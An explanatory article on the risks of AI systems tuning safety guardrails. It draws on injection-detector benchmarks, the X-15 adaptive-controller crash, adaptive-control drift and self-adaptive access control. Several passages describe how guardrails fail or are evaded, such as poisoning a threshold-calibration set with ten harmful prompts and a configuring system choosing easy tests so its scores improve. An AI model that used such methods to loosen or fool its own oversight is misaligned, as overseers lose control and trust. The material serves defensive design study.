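# Risks of letting AI systems configure their own safety controls

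## What it means for an AI system to set another system's safety controls

Companies often use a separate program to limit what an AI system can do, and sometimes another AI system now sets those limits. For example, an AI agent (a language model that can take actions as well as write text) might read a company's incoming mail, draft replies and send files. A second program checks each message before it leaves. It lets the agent send a project update to a manager but blocks the same update if it is addressed to someone outside the company. A third program, also an AI system, decides how strict that check should be. It reads the record of blocked messages and can change the check's sensitivity, add an address to a list of trusted recipients or write a new rule.

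The program that looks at each message is a *guardrail*, a component outside an AI model that screens, limits or blocks the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Its *safety configuration* consists of the settings, thresholds, rules, prompts and training data that determine how it behaves. The program that changes this configuration is the *configuring system*, and the agent that the guardrail restrains is the *protected system*.

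The agent acts, the guardrail judges individual actions, and the configuring system sets the rules for those judgements. The risks of letting AI do the configuring deserve separate treatment because a configuration mistake can affect many more actions. If the agent makes a mistake, it produces one bad email, which the guardrail may still stop. If the guardrail makes a mistake, it wrongly allows or blocks one email. A mistake by the configuring system affects every message the guardrail checks until someone notices.

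Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, describe a guardrail in which judging is easy to tell apart from configuring. The guardrail turns each action of an agent into a record with eight fields, including the action, the data, the recipient and the authorization. It then applies rules to the record, such as refusing the action if the data is confidential and the recipient is external. The same record always gets the same answer. A language model does part of the judging when it fills in the record from the raw event, and it can make errors. A language model also helps configure the guardrail by proposing new rules after the guardrail has made mistakes.

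*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar distinction for all software that modifies itself while running. It separates the requirements on the target system from the requirements on the process that adapts it. Even if a guardrail passes every test, the system that configures it can later make it ineffective.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

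Many guardrails score each input and compare the score with a threshold. Under the usual rule, which Wang and Li (2025) give in *OpenGuardrails*, the guardrail treats a text as unsafe if the estimated probability that it is unsafe reaches the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

At any threshold, the guardrail can make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs or actions it blocks. (When an AI model itself refuses harmless requests, researchers call this over-refusal.) The *miss rate* is the share of harmful ones it lets through. For an agent that reads email, harmful inputs include *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in material the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes.

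In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran two freely available injection detectors at two thresholds each. They measured missed attacks on a general test set and false positives on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about computer security.

| Detector | Threshold | Injections missed | Attack-like harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.5 | 14.2% | 21.6% |
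| ProtectAI | 0.002 (stricter) | 8.7% | 32.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.5 | 5.6% | 80.4% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.986 (looser) | 11.3% | 69.4% |

The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms than the last column suggests, but the direction of the change matters more than its exact size. Lowering ProtectAI's threshold stops about 5 more of every 100 injections and blocks about 11 more of every 100 harmless prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leaked file does compared with a delayed message, which the scores don't measure.

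Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a weak detector. Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tried the whole range of thresholds. No detector reached an F1 score of 0.95 while blocking at most 10% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The strongest detector gave about a third of all the attack-like harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more, far above any reasonable cut-off.

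That detector's alarms are less reliable when attacks are rare. If one input in ten is an attack, 89% of its alarms are correct, but at one in a thousand, which Shire and Kim consider realistic, only 7% are. A configuring system that learns from alarms would then see about thirteen false alarms for each true one, and most of the complaints it received would be reasons to loosen the guardrail.

A setting that works for one kind of traffic can be useless for another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the material that agents receive from their tools. One of them, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a routine notice that a password had changed. At its default threshold, it would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless tool outputs, PIGuard caught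 2.1% of the AgentDojo injections. At the same false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of the injections in another benchmark, BIPIA, but its training data had included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. An AI system that tuned PIGuard on BIPIA would report an excellent result and leave an agent like AgentDojo's almost undefended.

### Why people hand the settings over

The oldest reason to automate configuration is that there are too many settings to manage by hand. In a tutorial on its DB2 database, IBM (2004) counted almost 150 configuration parameters and acknowledged that users did not know how to choose the values or how they might interact. Ganek and Corbi (2003), in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, put the number across a company's systems in the thousands. They also reported that operator error caused about 40% of computer outages, which they attributed to complexity and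 the pressure to decide within seconds rather than to poor training. Any fair comparison of automated and manual configuration has to include that figure or a similar one, because people also make mistakes when they set controls by hand.

Guardrails are also becoming configurable. Wang and Li's platform accepts a different threshold and list of forbidden categories with each request, so a bank can focus on data leaks while a creative-writing site turns off the political content filter.

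Safety settings can also become outdated when the underlying model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, so measuring ranking quality did not reveal the problem. Someone has to reset the threshold after an update, but the company that runs the guardrail may not control when updates arrive.

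Speed is another argument for letting an AI system set safety controls. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, argues that a fixed guardrail stays open to a newly discovered attack until people write and release a patch. His own system writes a new rule about two seconds after it detects a breach. But his results support the speed argument less than they first appear to. Only 0.27% of attacks succeeded against the full system, and Slater attributes this mainly to a model that inspects every response before the user sees it. He expects that the success rate would have stayed low without the learned rules, which mainly made blocking cheaper and faster.

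### The MAPE-K loop

The standard design for software that adjusts other software comes from IBM. In 2001 the company launched a programme on "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, divides a self-managing component into a managed element, which does the useful work, and an autonomic manager, which monitors and adjusts the element. The manager repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) using a shared store of knowledge. The design was later called MAPE-K, from the initials of the four steps and "knowledge". *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) dates the model under that name to IBM's work of 2005.

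Suppose the company with the email agent hires an accounting firm, and the guardrail stops every file the agent tries to send there. In the monitor step, the configuring system collects the stopped messages and the complaints from staff. In the analyse step, it compares the false positive rate with its target and finds that most of the new complaints concern one outside address. In the plan step, it chooses between raising the threshold for all mail and adding the firm to the trusted recipients. In the execute step, it writes the change into the guardrail. The loop then starts again, and the monitor step picks up the effects of the change. Every step draws on the knowledge store, which holds information such as the company's goals, the current settings and a log of earlier changes.

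The managed element in this example is the guardrail rather than the agent. The loop controls the guardrail, which controls the agent, so the configuring system can determine which emails go out without handling any of them.

Slater builds the same loop almost entirely out of language models. GPT-4o does the monitoring and analysis by reading each exchange and deciding whether the response is a breach. GPT-4 Turbo does the planning by turning the breach into a general rule, either a text pattern to match or an example to compare with later prompts. A filter executes the rules, and a store of active rules serves as the knowledge. In each trial, the system started with an empty store, faced 520 attack prompts and wrote about 240 rules.

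In the IBM design, people's only remaining task is to state the goals. Kephart and Chess expected automation to greatly reduce human error, but also to greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying a goal. They also foresaw that an attacker who could manipulate those high-level goals would gain much more leverage than in an ordinary system.

### Degrees of delegation

IBM expected companies to hand over control gradually, and Ganek and Corbi described five levels of automation. At the third level, the system recommends actions and staff approve them. At the fourth, it acts by itself within agreed service levels, and at the fifth, it is guided only by business policy. For safety settings, four degrees of delegation are more useful because they also cover control over the evidence.

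In the most cautious arrangement, the configuring system proposes a change and a person confirms it. For example, an email system might suggest trusting the company's accounting firm, but the change takes effect only if a staff member agrees. This protects the company only to the extent that the staff member is attentive, and attention tends to fade after many routine requests.

Under bounded delegation, the system applies changes itself but cannot cross certain *fixed limits*, which it has no power to change. For example, it might be free to move the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 but unable to let confidential files leave the company. In VEPA, which roughly fits this category, a language model proposes rules and a conventional program rejects any that are malformed or that contradict another rule. A check that a proposed rule or setting must pass before it takes effect is called a *write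 gate*. A rule can be consistent with all the others and still be bad, so Nguyen and colleagues added a requirement that a rule gains authority only once enough evidence supports it and loses that authority when later feedback contradicts it.

A configuring system with open delegation can apply any change. Slater's system comes close to this. Its write gate checks only that a new rule has the right format, and the rule then takes effect immediately. People can review the rule and switch it off afterwards.

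Delegation is complete when the system also chooses the tests that others use to judge its changes. If an email system picks its own test messages, its reported false positive rate can fall because the guardrail has improved or because the messages have become easier. The messages can become easier without the system intending to deceive anyone, because an automatic search for better scores will find easy tests if it can. When someone else picks the messages, a bad change at least has a chance of showing up in the results.

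An AI system can have more control over some settings than others. For example, a company might let it change a threshold freely but require a signature for each new trusted recipient.

### Five questions to ask of any such system

The degree of delegation leaves out a good deal, including where the system gets its information. Five questions bring out the rest:

1. What measure does the configuring system optimise?
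2. Which of its inputs can outsiders influence?
3. What may it change?
4. Who checks the change?
5. How can someone undo the change?

In the email example, anyone who can email the company influences what the monitor step collects. The checker may be a person, a write gate or another AI model, and some designs also require an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets its safety requirements. As for undoing changes, Kephart and Chess imagined an accounting system that installs an upgrade, finds faulty output within minutes and returns to the old version. A guardrail's settings can be restored just as quickly, but that doesn't bring back emails already sent under the wrong settings.

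Even a very simple system for configuring safety controls can be vulnerable to attack. After a model update, a company can repair a stale probe by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts and moving the threshold to the point where 1% of them set off an alarm. This procedure optimises the false positive rate and can change only the threshold. Its only input is the stored set, which outsiders can influence if they can supply prompts or edit the file. Shire and Kim tested this kind of attack, called *poisoning*, which shapes the data a system learns from so that it learns the wrong thing. In their test, 10 of the 1,000 stored prompts were harmful ones with very high scores. Those ten took up the top 1%, so the threshold rose to their level, and the probe then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

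The false positive rate on the stored set was exactly on target, so a checker who used the same prompts would have approved the change, while one with a separate collection of known attacks would have seen the damage immediately. Restoring the old threshold would not fully repair the damage, because that threshold suited the model before the update and now, in the worst case, blocks 15% of harmless prompts.

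## A flight controller that tuned itself: the X-15 crash of 1967

Engineers built controllers that adjusted their own settings decades before anyone put an AI system in charge of a guardrail. One such controller flew in the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force operated from 1959 to 1968. On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 broke up in the air and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only flight accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

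The controller contained no AI, but it was structured much like a configurable guardrail. One part steadied the aircraft, and another set how strongly the first part acted.

### Feedback gain

A feedback controller measures the gap between what a system is doing and what it should be doing, then acts to close it. The *gain* is the size of the action relative to the size of the gap. On the X-15, it was the number of degrees the tail surfaces moved for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. At a gain of 0.5, if the nose rose 4 degrees per second faster than the pilot wanted, the controller moved the tail surfaces 2 degrees to oppose the excess rotation.

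With too little gain, the aircraft wobbles for a long time after each disturbance. Too much gain is more dangerous because the tail surfaces take time to move. A strong correction arrives late and overshoots, and the next correction has to undo it. Above a certain value, called the *critical gain*, the oscillation sustains itself.

The critical gain depends on the density of the air. Near the ground, a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, so the critical gain is low. At the top of the X-15's highest flight, 354,200 feet, there was almost no air for the tail to push against, so the controller could safely use a very high gain. During re-entry, the aircraft went from almost no air to dense air within a minute or two.

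### How the MH-96 set its gain

Pilots of the first two X-15s chose the gain with a switch. The third X-15 had the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell controller that set its own gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller was meant to keep the gain close to the critical value throughout the flight without measuring the air.

To do this the MH-96 watched for the first symptom of too much gain. As the gain nears the critical value, the servo-actuators that move the tail begin a small, regular oscillation at a known frequency. A filter passed signals near that frequency and blocked the rest, and a circuit compared the strength of what remained with a fixed reference level. If the oscillation was weaker than the reference, a motor raised the gain. If it was stronger, the motor lowered the gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive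 Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, who rebuilt the controller in simulation, write the rule as

y = |G(s)δ| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G(s) is the filter and k is the reference level. A positive y lowers the gain and a negative y raises it.

The method had advantages. Its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the system had only two persistent failures in 65 flights. During re-entry, it damped out oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain controllers. In a simulator, it kept the X-15 flyable at stability values that made the aircraft impossible to handle without it.

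But the rule worked only if oscillation near the chosen frequency came from the servo-actuators. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, list turbulence, airframe vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements as other sources. Any of these could make the MH-96 lower a gain that was not too high. A very large signal, such as a hard pull on the stick, could instead drive the electronics to their limit and hide the small oscillation. The MH-96 would then raise the gain past the critical value. NASA had seen this on two flights, in which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

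A gain that was too low did little harm in the atmosphere, because even the minimum gave acceptable handling. It mattered more above the atmosphere, where the air is too thin for the tail to work and the pilot steers with small rockets called reaction controls. The MH-96 also used the gain to switch these rockets. Because high gain normally meant thin air, the system turned them on when the average gain rose to 90% and off when it fell to 60%. In simulator tests before the first flight, a sharp movement of the stick had lowered the gain enough to switch the rockets off briefly. The engineers changed the filter and the switching logic to prevent this, but electrical noise could still lower the gain and switch the rockets off.

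### The flight

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline of the flight. Adams's X-15 dropped from a B-52 bomber at 10:30:07 and began to climb. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod started arcing. Nobody had tested this equipment for high-altitude flight, because the programme did not require such tests for equipment it considered non-critical. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

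The noise repeatedly pushed the gain below the critical value and slowed its return. Adams's steering rockets were therefore off for most of his time above the atmosphere, and no light or instrument indicated this. According to Thompson and Welsh, by bad luck the rockets had just come back on each time the flight plan called for a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded.

Adams also had warning lights for his flight computer and instruments, and he had switched his main attitude indicator to a special mode for precise pointing, which looked like the normal mode but meant something different. The aircraft had begun to drift to the right during an earlier manoeuvre. At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the rockets with a separate stick, and from then on his movements were consistent with reading the instrument as if it were in its normal mode. He turned the aircraft further off course until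 it was flying sideways. The normal rocket system would have resisted the turn if it had been working. Controllers on the ground had no display of heading, and at 10:33:25 they told Adams that he was in "real good shape".

At 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin. NASA had no recommended way to recover an X-15 from a spin, but Adams's had stopped by about 120,000 feet, through some combination of his control inputs and the aircraft's natural stability. According to NASA's biographical page *Michael J. Adams*, he then had a good chance of rolling upright and landing.

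During the spin, Adams held the stick hard over and the aircraft rotated fast. The large signals this produced hid the small oscillation, so the MH-96 raised every gain to its maximum. The aircraft then fell into thicker air, where those gains were far too high, and at 10:34:37 the pitch control began to oscillate. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. The forces exceeded the airframe's limits, and 17 seconds later it started to break up.

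The previous section's five questions apply to the MH-96 as follows. The controller was designed to set the highest gain that did not produce too much oscillation. Anything that shook the aircraft or disturbed its wiring could affect the controller's input, though nobody was trying to mislead it, as attackers may with the access-control systems in the next section. It could change the gain only between a fixed minimum and maximum, but it also controlled the rockets through the gain. Monitoring circuits checked for broken components, but neither they nor the ground crew checked whether the gain suited the conditions. Adams could have reduced the gain by hand or disengaged the system, but he had only seconds to do it, under violent acceleration, and no indication that the gain was the problem.

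### What remains disputed

The official accident board blamed distraction, misread instruments and possible vertigo for the loss of heading, and the MH-96 for the breakup. Barshi and colleagues agree about the breakup but call the vertigo explanation speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared, and that Adams would probably have avoided the final oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control. He was supposed to disengage it but apparently forgot.

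Thompson and Welsh assign the blame differently, to both the aircraft's hardware and its controller. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation even with the same controller. But they conclude that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations. It had functioned as its designers intended, but in a combination of conditions they had not considered.

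Dydek and colleagues tested another explanation in 2008 by simulating the aircraft and the MH-96 together. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off heading, departed from its path near the top of the climb and went into a rapid roll, while the gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin.

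This shows that a fault of that kind could lead to a similar crash, but it is weak evidence about what happened in 1967. Thompson and Welsh, working from the flight's own data, describe noise in the gain and rockets that switched off, but report no lasting loss of a tail surface. Dydek and colleagues also simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller in place of the MH-96, and it completed the flight despite the fault. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That conclusion is too strong, because their simulation replaced the pilot with an automatic loop and so left out the possibility of a pilot misreading a display.

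### A proof that depends on the model

Dydek and colleagues point out that the MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. Later adaptive controllers had such proofs, but *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed how they can fail. The journal printed the paper with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because it had already caused much discussion.

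Their example starts with a *plant*, the control theorist's word for the system under control. The designer believes that its output y responds to the control signal u according to

dy/dt = −y + 2u

and wants it to behave like a faster *reference model*, whose output m follows a command r:

dm/dt = −3m + 3r

The controller uses u = c·r − f·y, where c is the gain on the command and f is the feedback gain. Substituting this into the first equation shows that the plant matches the model exactly when c = 1.5 and f = 1. The designer does not know the plant's true numbers, so the controller has to find these gains by itself. It measures the error e = y − m and adjusts the gains by the *adaptation law*

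dc/dt = −γ·e·r  and  df/dt = γ·e·y

where γ sets the speed of learning. If the output is positive and too high, for example, f rises and pulls it down.

The proof of stability uses a quantity that combines the error with the distance of the gains from their ideal values:

V = e²/2 + [(c − 1.5)² + (f − 1)²]/γ

Under the equations above, dV/dt = −3e², which is never positive. V can therefore never grow, and neither gain can run away.

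The real plant in the example has an additional, faster response that the designer left out. In control theory's notation, where s stands for the rate of change, the assumed plant is 2/(s + 1) and the real one is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

For slow signals the second factor is almost exactly 1, so ordinary tests would hardly reveal it. But it makes the real plant unstable once the gain f exceeds about 17, whereas the assumed plant is stable for any positive f.

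That would not matter if f stayed near 1. But if the command is constant and a small regular disturbance affects the measured output, the output consists of a steady part plus a ripple. The ripple appears in both e and y, so the law for f multiplies it by itself. The result is never negative, so f creeps upward. The larger f pulls the steady output slightly below the command, and the law for c then raises c, which brings the output most of the way back. Both gains keep climbing, each at a rate of about γW/2 if learning is slow, where W is the average of the squared ripple.

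The average error gives almost no warning. With a command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 in each direction, the output at first averages only about 2% below the command. Any pair of gains with 2c = 1 + 2f keeps the steady output at the right level, so the gains can move far along that line while performance looks fine.

The drift can also speed up. At 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second, the real plant responds half a cycle late, so feedback that should cancel a ripple reinforces it. The feedback multiplies the ripple by 1/(1 − f/17), which is 1.06 when f = 1, rises to 2 when f = 8.5 and reaches about 10 when f = 15.3. A larger ripple makes f rise faster, until the loop becomes unstable.

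A command that oscillates at this frequency causes the same failure without any disturbance. The output moves in the opposite direction to the command, and the adaptation law then raises both gains, which makes the opposite movement larger. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the time were not safe to rely on in practice, because every physical system has some dynamics that its model omits. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described the slow drift as a new kind of instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed settings.

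### Repairs and what they cost

Control theorists responded with several changes to the adaptation law. One was a *dead zone*, which stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a chosen threshold, so a small ripple no longer moves the gains. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be, because the drift returns if the threshold is too low, and a high threshold means the controller never corrects real errors below it.

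*Leakage* constantly pulls each gain back towards an initial estimate. Adding the term −σ(f − 1) to the law for f, and the matching term to the law for c, stops the drift in the example at about γW/(2σ) above the ideal value. Leakage works well in the example because the initial estimate is correct. If the estimate is wrong, leakage pulls the gains away from their correct values, and during quiet periods it gradually erases what the controller has learned. The strength of the pull must also be chosen carefully. Nhan Nguyen of NASA's Ames Research Center analysed a related modification on the Rohrs example and found a limiting value for its strength that depends on the kind of uncertainty in the plant.

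*Projection* keeps the gains inside a set that the designer fixes in advance. The modern controller of Dydek and colleagues uses a soft version, in which the ordinary law applies while the overall size of the gains is below a maximum, and an extra term pushes them back once they exceed it. In the Rohrs example, a ceiling of 10 on f would keep the drift well short of 17, but the controller could then never use a higher gain, even if the plant changed and needed one. The designer also can't be sure that 10 is safe without knowing something about the dynamics that the model leaves out.

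The MH-96 shows that a limit can be in force and still not prevent an accident. Its minimum gain was safe throughout the flight, but its maximum was safe only in thin air, and the aircraft broke up while the gain was within those limits.

The last repair changes the inputs instead of the adaptation law. A constant command does not reveal which of the many pairs of gains on the line 2c = 1 + 2f is right. A command that varies enough, which control theorists call *persistently exciting*, makes the wrong pairs produce visible errors, so the adaptation law can correct the gains. This requires deliberately disturbing a working system, and only at frequencies where the model is accurate, since variation at 16.1 radians per second would cause the failure it is meant to prevent.

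NASA did not give up on adaptive control after the crash. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller that uses ideas from the X-15 and is designed for the agency's heavy rocket, the Space Launch System.

### What carries over to AI guardrails

The MH-96 followed its rule correctly, but the signal it relied on no longer meant what its designers had assumed. An AI system that configures safety controls can fail the same way. Suppose the company with the email agent lets an AI system loosen its guardrail after any week without a reported leak. This rule is sensible while staff are looking for leaks and reporting them. If the reporting form breaks, the reports stop and the system loosens the guardrail every week. Someone who checked only whether the system applied the rule correctly would find nothing wrong. They would also have to check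 the signal, for instance by planting a test leak and seeing whether a report arrives.

The rockets' failure is also a reason to check what else depends on a setting before handing it over to an AI system. The rockets failed because engineers had used the gain to measure how thin the air was, and noise changed the gain when the air had not changed. A company might similarly require human approval for outgoing files only when the guardrail's threshold is at its strictest, assuming that a strict threshold means a dangerous week. A configuring system that relaxes the threshold to reduce complaints would then also remove the human approval, even if it had no permission to change the approval rule.

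The mathematics applies less well to guardrails. In the Rohrs example, anyone who knows the full plant can calculate that f must stay below about 17. No comparable equation connects a guardrail's threshold to the harm that gets through, so its fixed limits have to come from tests. Those tests can go out of date when the underlying model changes, as Shire and Kim found with their probes. An aircraft's controller also measures how the aircraft responded to its last correction within a fraction of a second, while a guardrail may get no signal that it let an attack through.

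## Access-control systems that rewrite their own rules, and how outsiders can steer them

People who misuse their access to an organisation's files have good reason to mislead the system that monitors them, whereas nobody tried to mislead the X-15's controller. Since the early 2010s researchers, many of them at the University of Kent, have built *self-adaptive authorisation* systems, which monitor how people use their permissions and automatically change those permissions when the use looks like abuse. These systems restrain people rather than AI models, and they follow rules that programmers wrote. But they share a problem with any AI system that adjusts a guardrail, because both base changes to the restrictions on the behaviour being restricted. Volunteers spent months trying to beat one of these systems, so the evidence on this problem includes measurements as well as arguments.

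### How permissions change automatically

Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have legitimate access, so ordinary access checks do little to stop those who turn malicious.

*Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (Montrieux, de Lemos and Bailey, 2019) describes the usual components of an access-control system. A *policy enforcement point* stands in front of a resource such as a file store. It sends each request to a *policy decision point*, which compares the user's rights with a written policy and decides whether to allow the request. The enforcement point then carries out the decision. A separate identity service stores each user's rights, so access can be withdrawn by changing either the rights a user holds or the rights the policy requires.

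A static access-control system gives the same answer to a request regardless of context. A dynamic one also uses context, so it might refuse a request for payroll records at three in the morning, but only if someone wrote that rule in advance. A self-adaptive system adds an *adaptation controller*, which runs a MAPE-K loop and can write, change or delete rules, or revoke a user's rights, at runtime. The controller is the configuring system, and the decision and enforcement points together are the guardrail.

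The main argument for the controller is speed. According to the University of Kent's *Self-Adaptive Authorization* page, a quick technical response limits the damage and gives people time to investigate and decide on a permanent one. Bailey, Chadwick and de Lemos (2014), in *Self-adaptive federated authorization infrastructures*, explored automatic changes for organisations that share access with one another. Da Silva, Diniz and colleagues (2018), in *Self-adaptive authorisation in OpenStack cloud platform*, applied the idea to insiders on a widely used cloud system.

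### A game people were free to cheat at

Bailey and de Lemos (2018), in *Evaluating Self-Adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures through Gamification*, tested a controller called SAAF on an online version of Snakes and Ladders. Players started with full access, but still needed permission for every roll and move. The researchers deliberately left flaws in the game and invited people to play honestly or dishonestly. Some tricks, such as ignoring a snake, needed no skill. Others involved altering the game's code in the browser, and one player produced a dice roll of 64.

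SAAF had a list of ten violations and seven possible responses. One player's game went like this:

| Seconds into the game | Violation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Rolled repeatedly without moving | None |
| 67 | Rolled repeatedly without moving | Warning |
| 88 | Ignored a snake | Lower level of access |
| 92 | Rolled repeatedly without moving | Lower level of access |
| 128 | Ignored a snake | Lower level of access |
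| 140 | Rolled repeatedly without moving | Removal of all access |

At 140 seconds, the log of permission requests again showed rolls with no moves between them. A probe, a small monitoring program, passed the log to the controller, which matched the pattern to its rule against repeated rolling and looked up the player's earlier violations. The controller then put a new digital certificate with no rights in the identity service, so the decision point would reject any further request to roll. The response took 216 milliseconds.

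The written policy stayed the same throughout. SAAF would change the policy only if it could not change an individual's rights, for example because the link to the identity service had failed. It could then stop trusting the identity provider (the organisation that vouches for a group of users) or deactivate the policy, which would end all access for everyone. A fault in one component could therefore cause everyone to lose access because one user had cheated.

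Over the three open phases of the experiment, SAAF detected 1,246 violations and responded to 1,203 of them, or 97%. That figure counts decisions to do nothing, the usual response to a first minor offence, and excludes violations SAAF failed to detect, so it does not measure the share of attacks stopped. Four accounts beat the system with undetected code injections, and the researchers updated the controller themselves after each phase to catch the new attacks. A wrongly configured probe caused 23 of the 43 failed responses. The other 20 failed because several violations arrived together and SAAF handled them one at a time.

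Bailey and de Lemos asked ten people to play the game by the rules before they opened it to cheats. The ten players still committed 50 violations in 269 games, all by mistake, so a controller that removed access at the first violation would have locked out honest players. But SAAF's leniency also let cheats commit some violations without losing access, and some appear to have used this carefully. In the games that cheats won in six turns or fewer, they committed only one violation per game.

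Warnings had little effect. All 177 players who received one broke the rules again, and 151 of them went on to commit a new kind of violation. Losing permission worked better. Of the 139 players who had a request refused, 46 committed no further violations, although some of those 46 had stopped playing. Thirty players responded to sanctions by opening new accounts, which started with full access and no record. Users of a public AI service can often do the same, though employees could not easily do so. Since the players knew that cheating was allowed, these figures are better evidence of what people can do to such a controller than of how often employees would try.

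A later study, *Malicious Changeload for the Resilience Evaluation of Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (Bailey and de Lemos, 2020), used simulated insiders. The system consistently stopped their abuse under both normal and heavy load, with little effect on the rest of the infrastructure. Because a simulation can be repeated exactly, it is a good test of whether the controller works as intended, but it is a weaker test against opponents who change tactics after a warning, as most of the players did.

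SAAF does better on some of the five questions than on others. It was meant to choose a response that did less harm than the violation, and an automatic check kept its changes consistent with requirements such as access to business-critical systems. But no person approved individual changes, and most of the evidence came from the players' own actions. SAAF does worst on undoing changes, because none of its seven responses restored access. Montrieux and colleagues warn that a system unable to lift its restrictions would tend towards locking out all its users. They suggest following each quick decision with a slower analysis of more data, which could reactivate an account if the first decision was wrong.

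### Turning the controller against its users

Montrieux and colleagues also list ways adaptation can create new weaknesses. Their examples come from an imaginary household whose energy system controls the heating and shares data with outside companies, so they describe what could happen rather than what has been measured.

An attacker could trick the controller into banning someone else. In one scenario, a couple are on one continent when somebody logs in with their password from another. The controller shuts out both the intruder and the couple, who must reset the password from their home network. That is sensible if the password has been stolen, but it also means that one suspicious login can lock the couple out, and if they are travelling, they stay locked out until they get home.

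An attacker could also trigger adaptation so often that the service becomes unusable. Some authorisation servers have to restart to load a new policy, and a restart may end every user's session. Someone who finds out which actions cause a restart can repeat them and keep forcing legitimate users to log in again, even though each restart may be a correct response to a real violation.

The controller may also plan a change that the enforcement points cannot carry out. Suppose an outside heating service has been compromised, and the controller decides to delete the service's rights from the policy and reload it. PERMIS, the authorisation server that Bailey and de Lemos used in their game, cannot reload a policy without restarting. If the plan does not include a restart, it fails, and the attacker keeps access while the controller may record the problem as solved. A half-completed change can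 be worse, because it may lock everyone out or let everyone in. Restoring the old policy is not a full remedy, since it permitted the abuse. Montrieux and colleagues recommend plans with alternatives for each step, such as restarting the whole system on a restricted but trusted policy if the new one will not load.

Some components may also belong to other organisations. If a user logged in through an outside identity provider, the controller can ask the provider to ban that user but can't force it to. The controller's only other option may be to reject everyone who logs in through that provider.

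A controller may also be unable to detect that it has reached its limits. SAAF's misconfigured probe is a small example, since the report never arrived and the controller had no violation to respond to. The controller's record of who has which permissions can also become wrong. If it shows that a suspicious user has few permissions when the user has many, the controller will treat a serious threat as minor. Montrieux and colleagues want a controller to shut itself down or hand over to another when it reaches its limits. This works for limits that someone has thought to test for, such as an unreachable server, but nothing obvious would cause a controller with a wrong record to stop.

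Finally, an attacker can learn how a predictable controller responds. The household's electricity company, for instance, may read the meter too often, lose some access and afterwards stay just below the limit. Montrieux and colleagues suggest that the controller choose at random between responses that are about equally good. However, this makes it harder for staff to test the controller or to explain to a user why a colleague got only a warning for the same behaviour.

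### Attacks that stop a system from settling

In the mid-2000s, Boston University computer scientists Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta described a more general way to exploit systems that adjust themselves, which they called a *reduction-of-quality* (RoQ) attack. An ordinary denial-of-service attack continuously floods a system with more traffic than it can handle. Their paper, *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources*, showed that an attacker can do a great deal of damage with much less traffic by targeting the system's adjustments. Each short disturbance makes the system adjust, and the next one comes when it has nearly recovered, so the system keeps moving between settings and never stays long at a good one.

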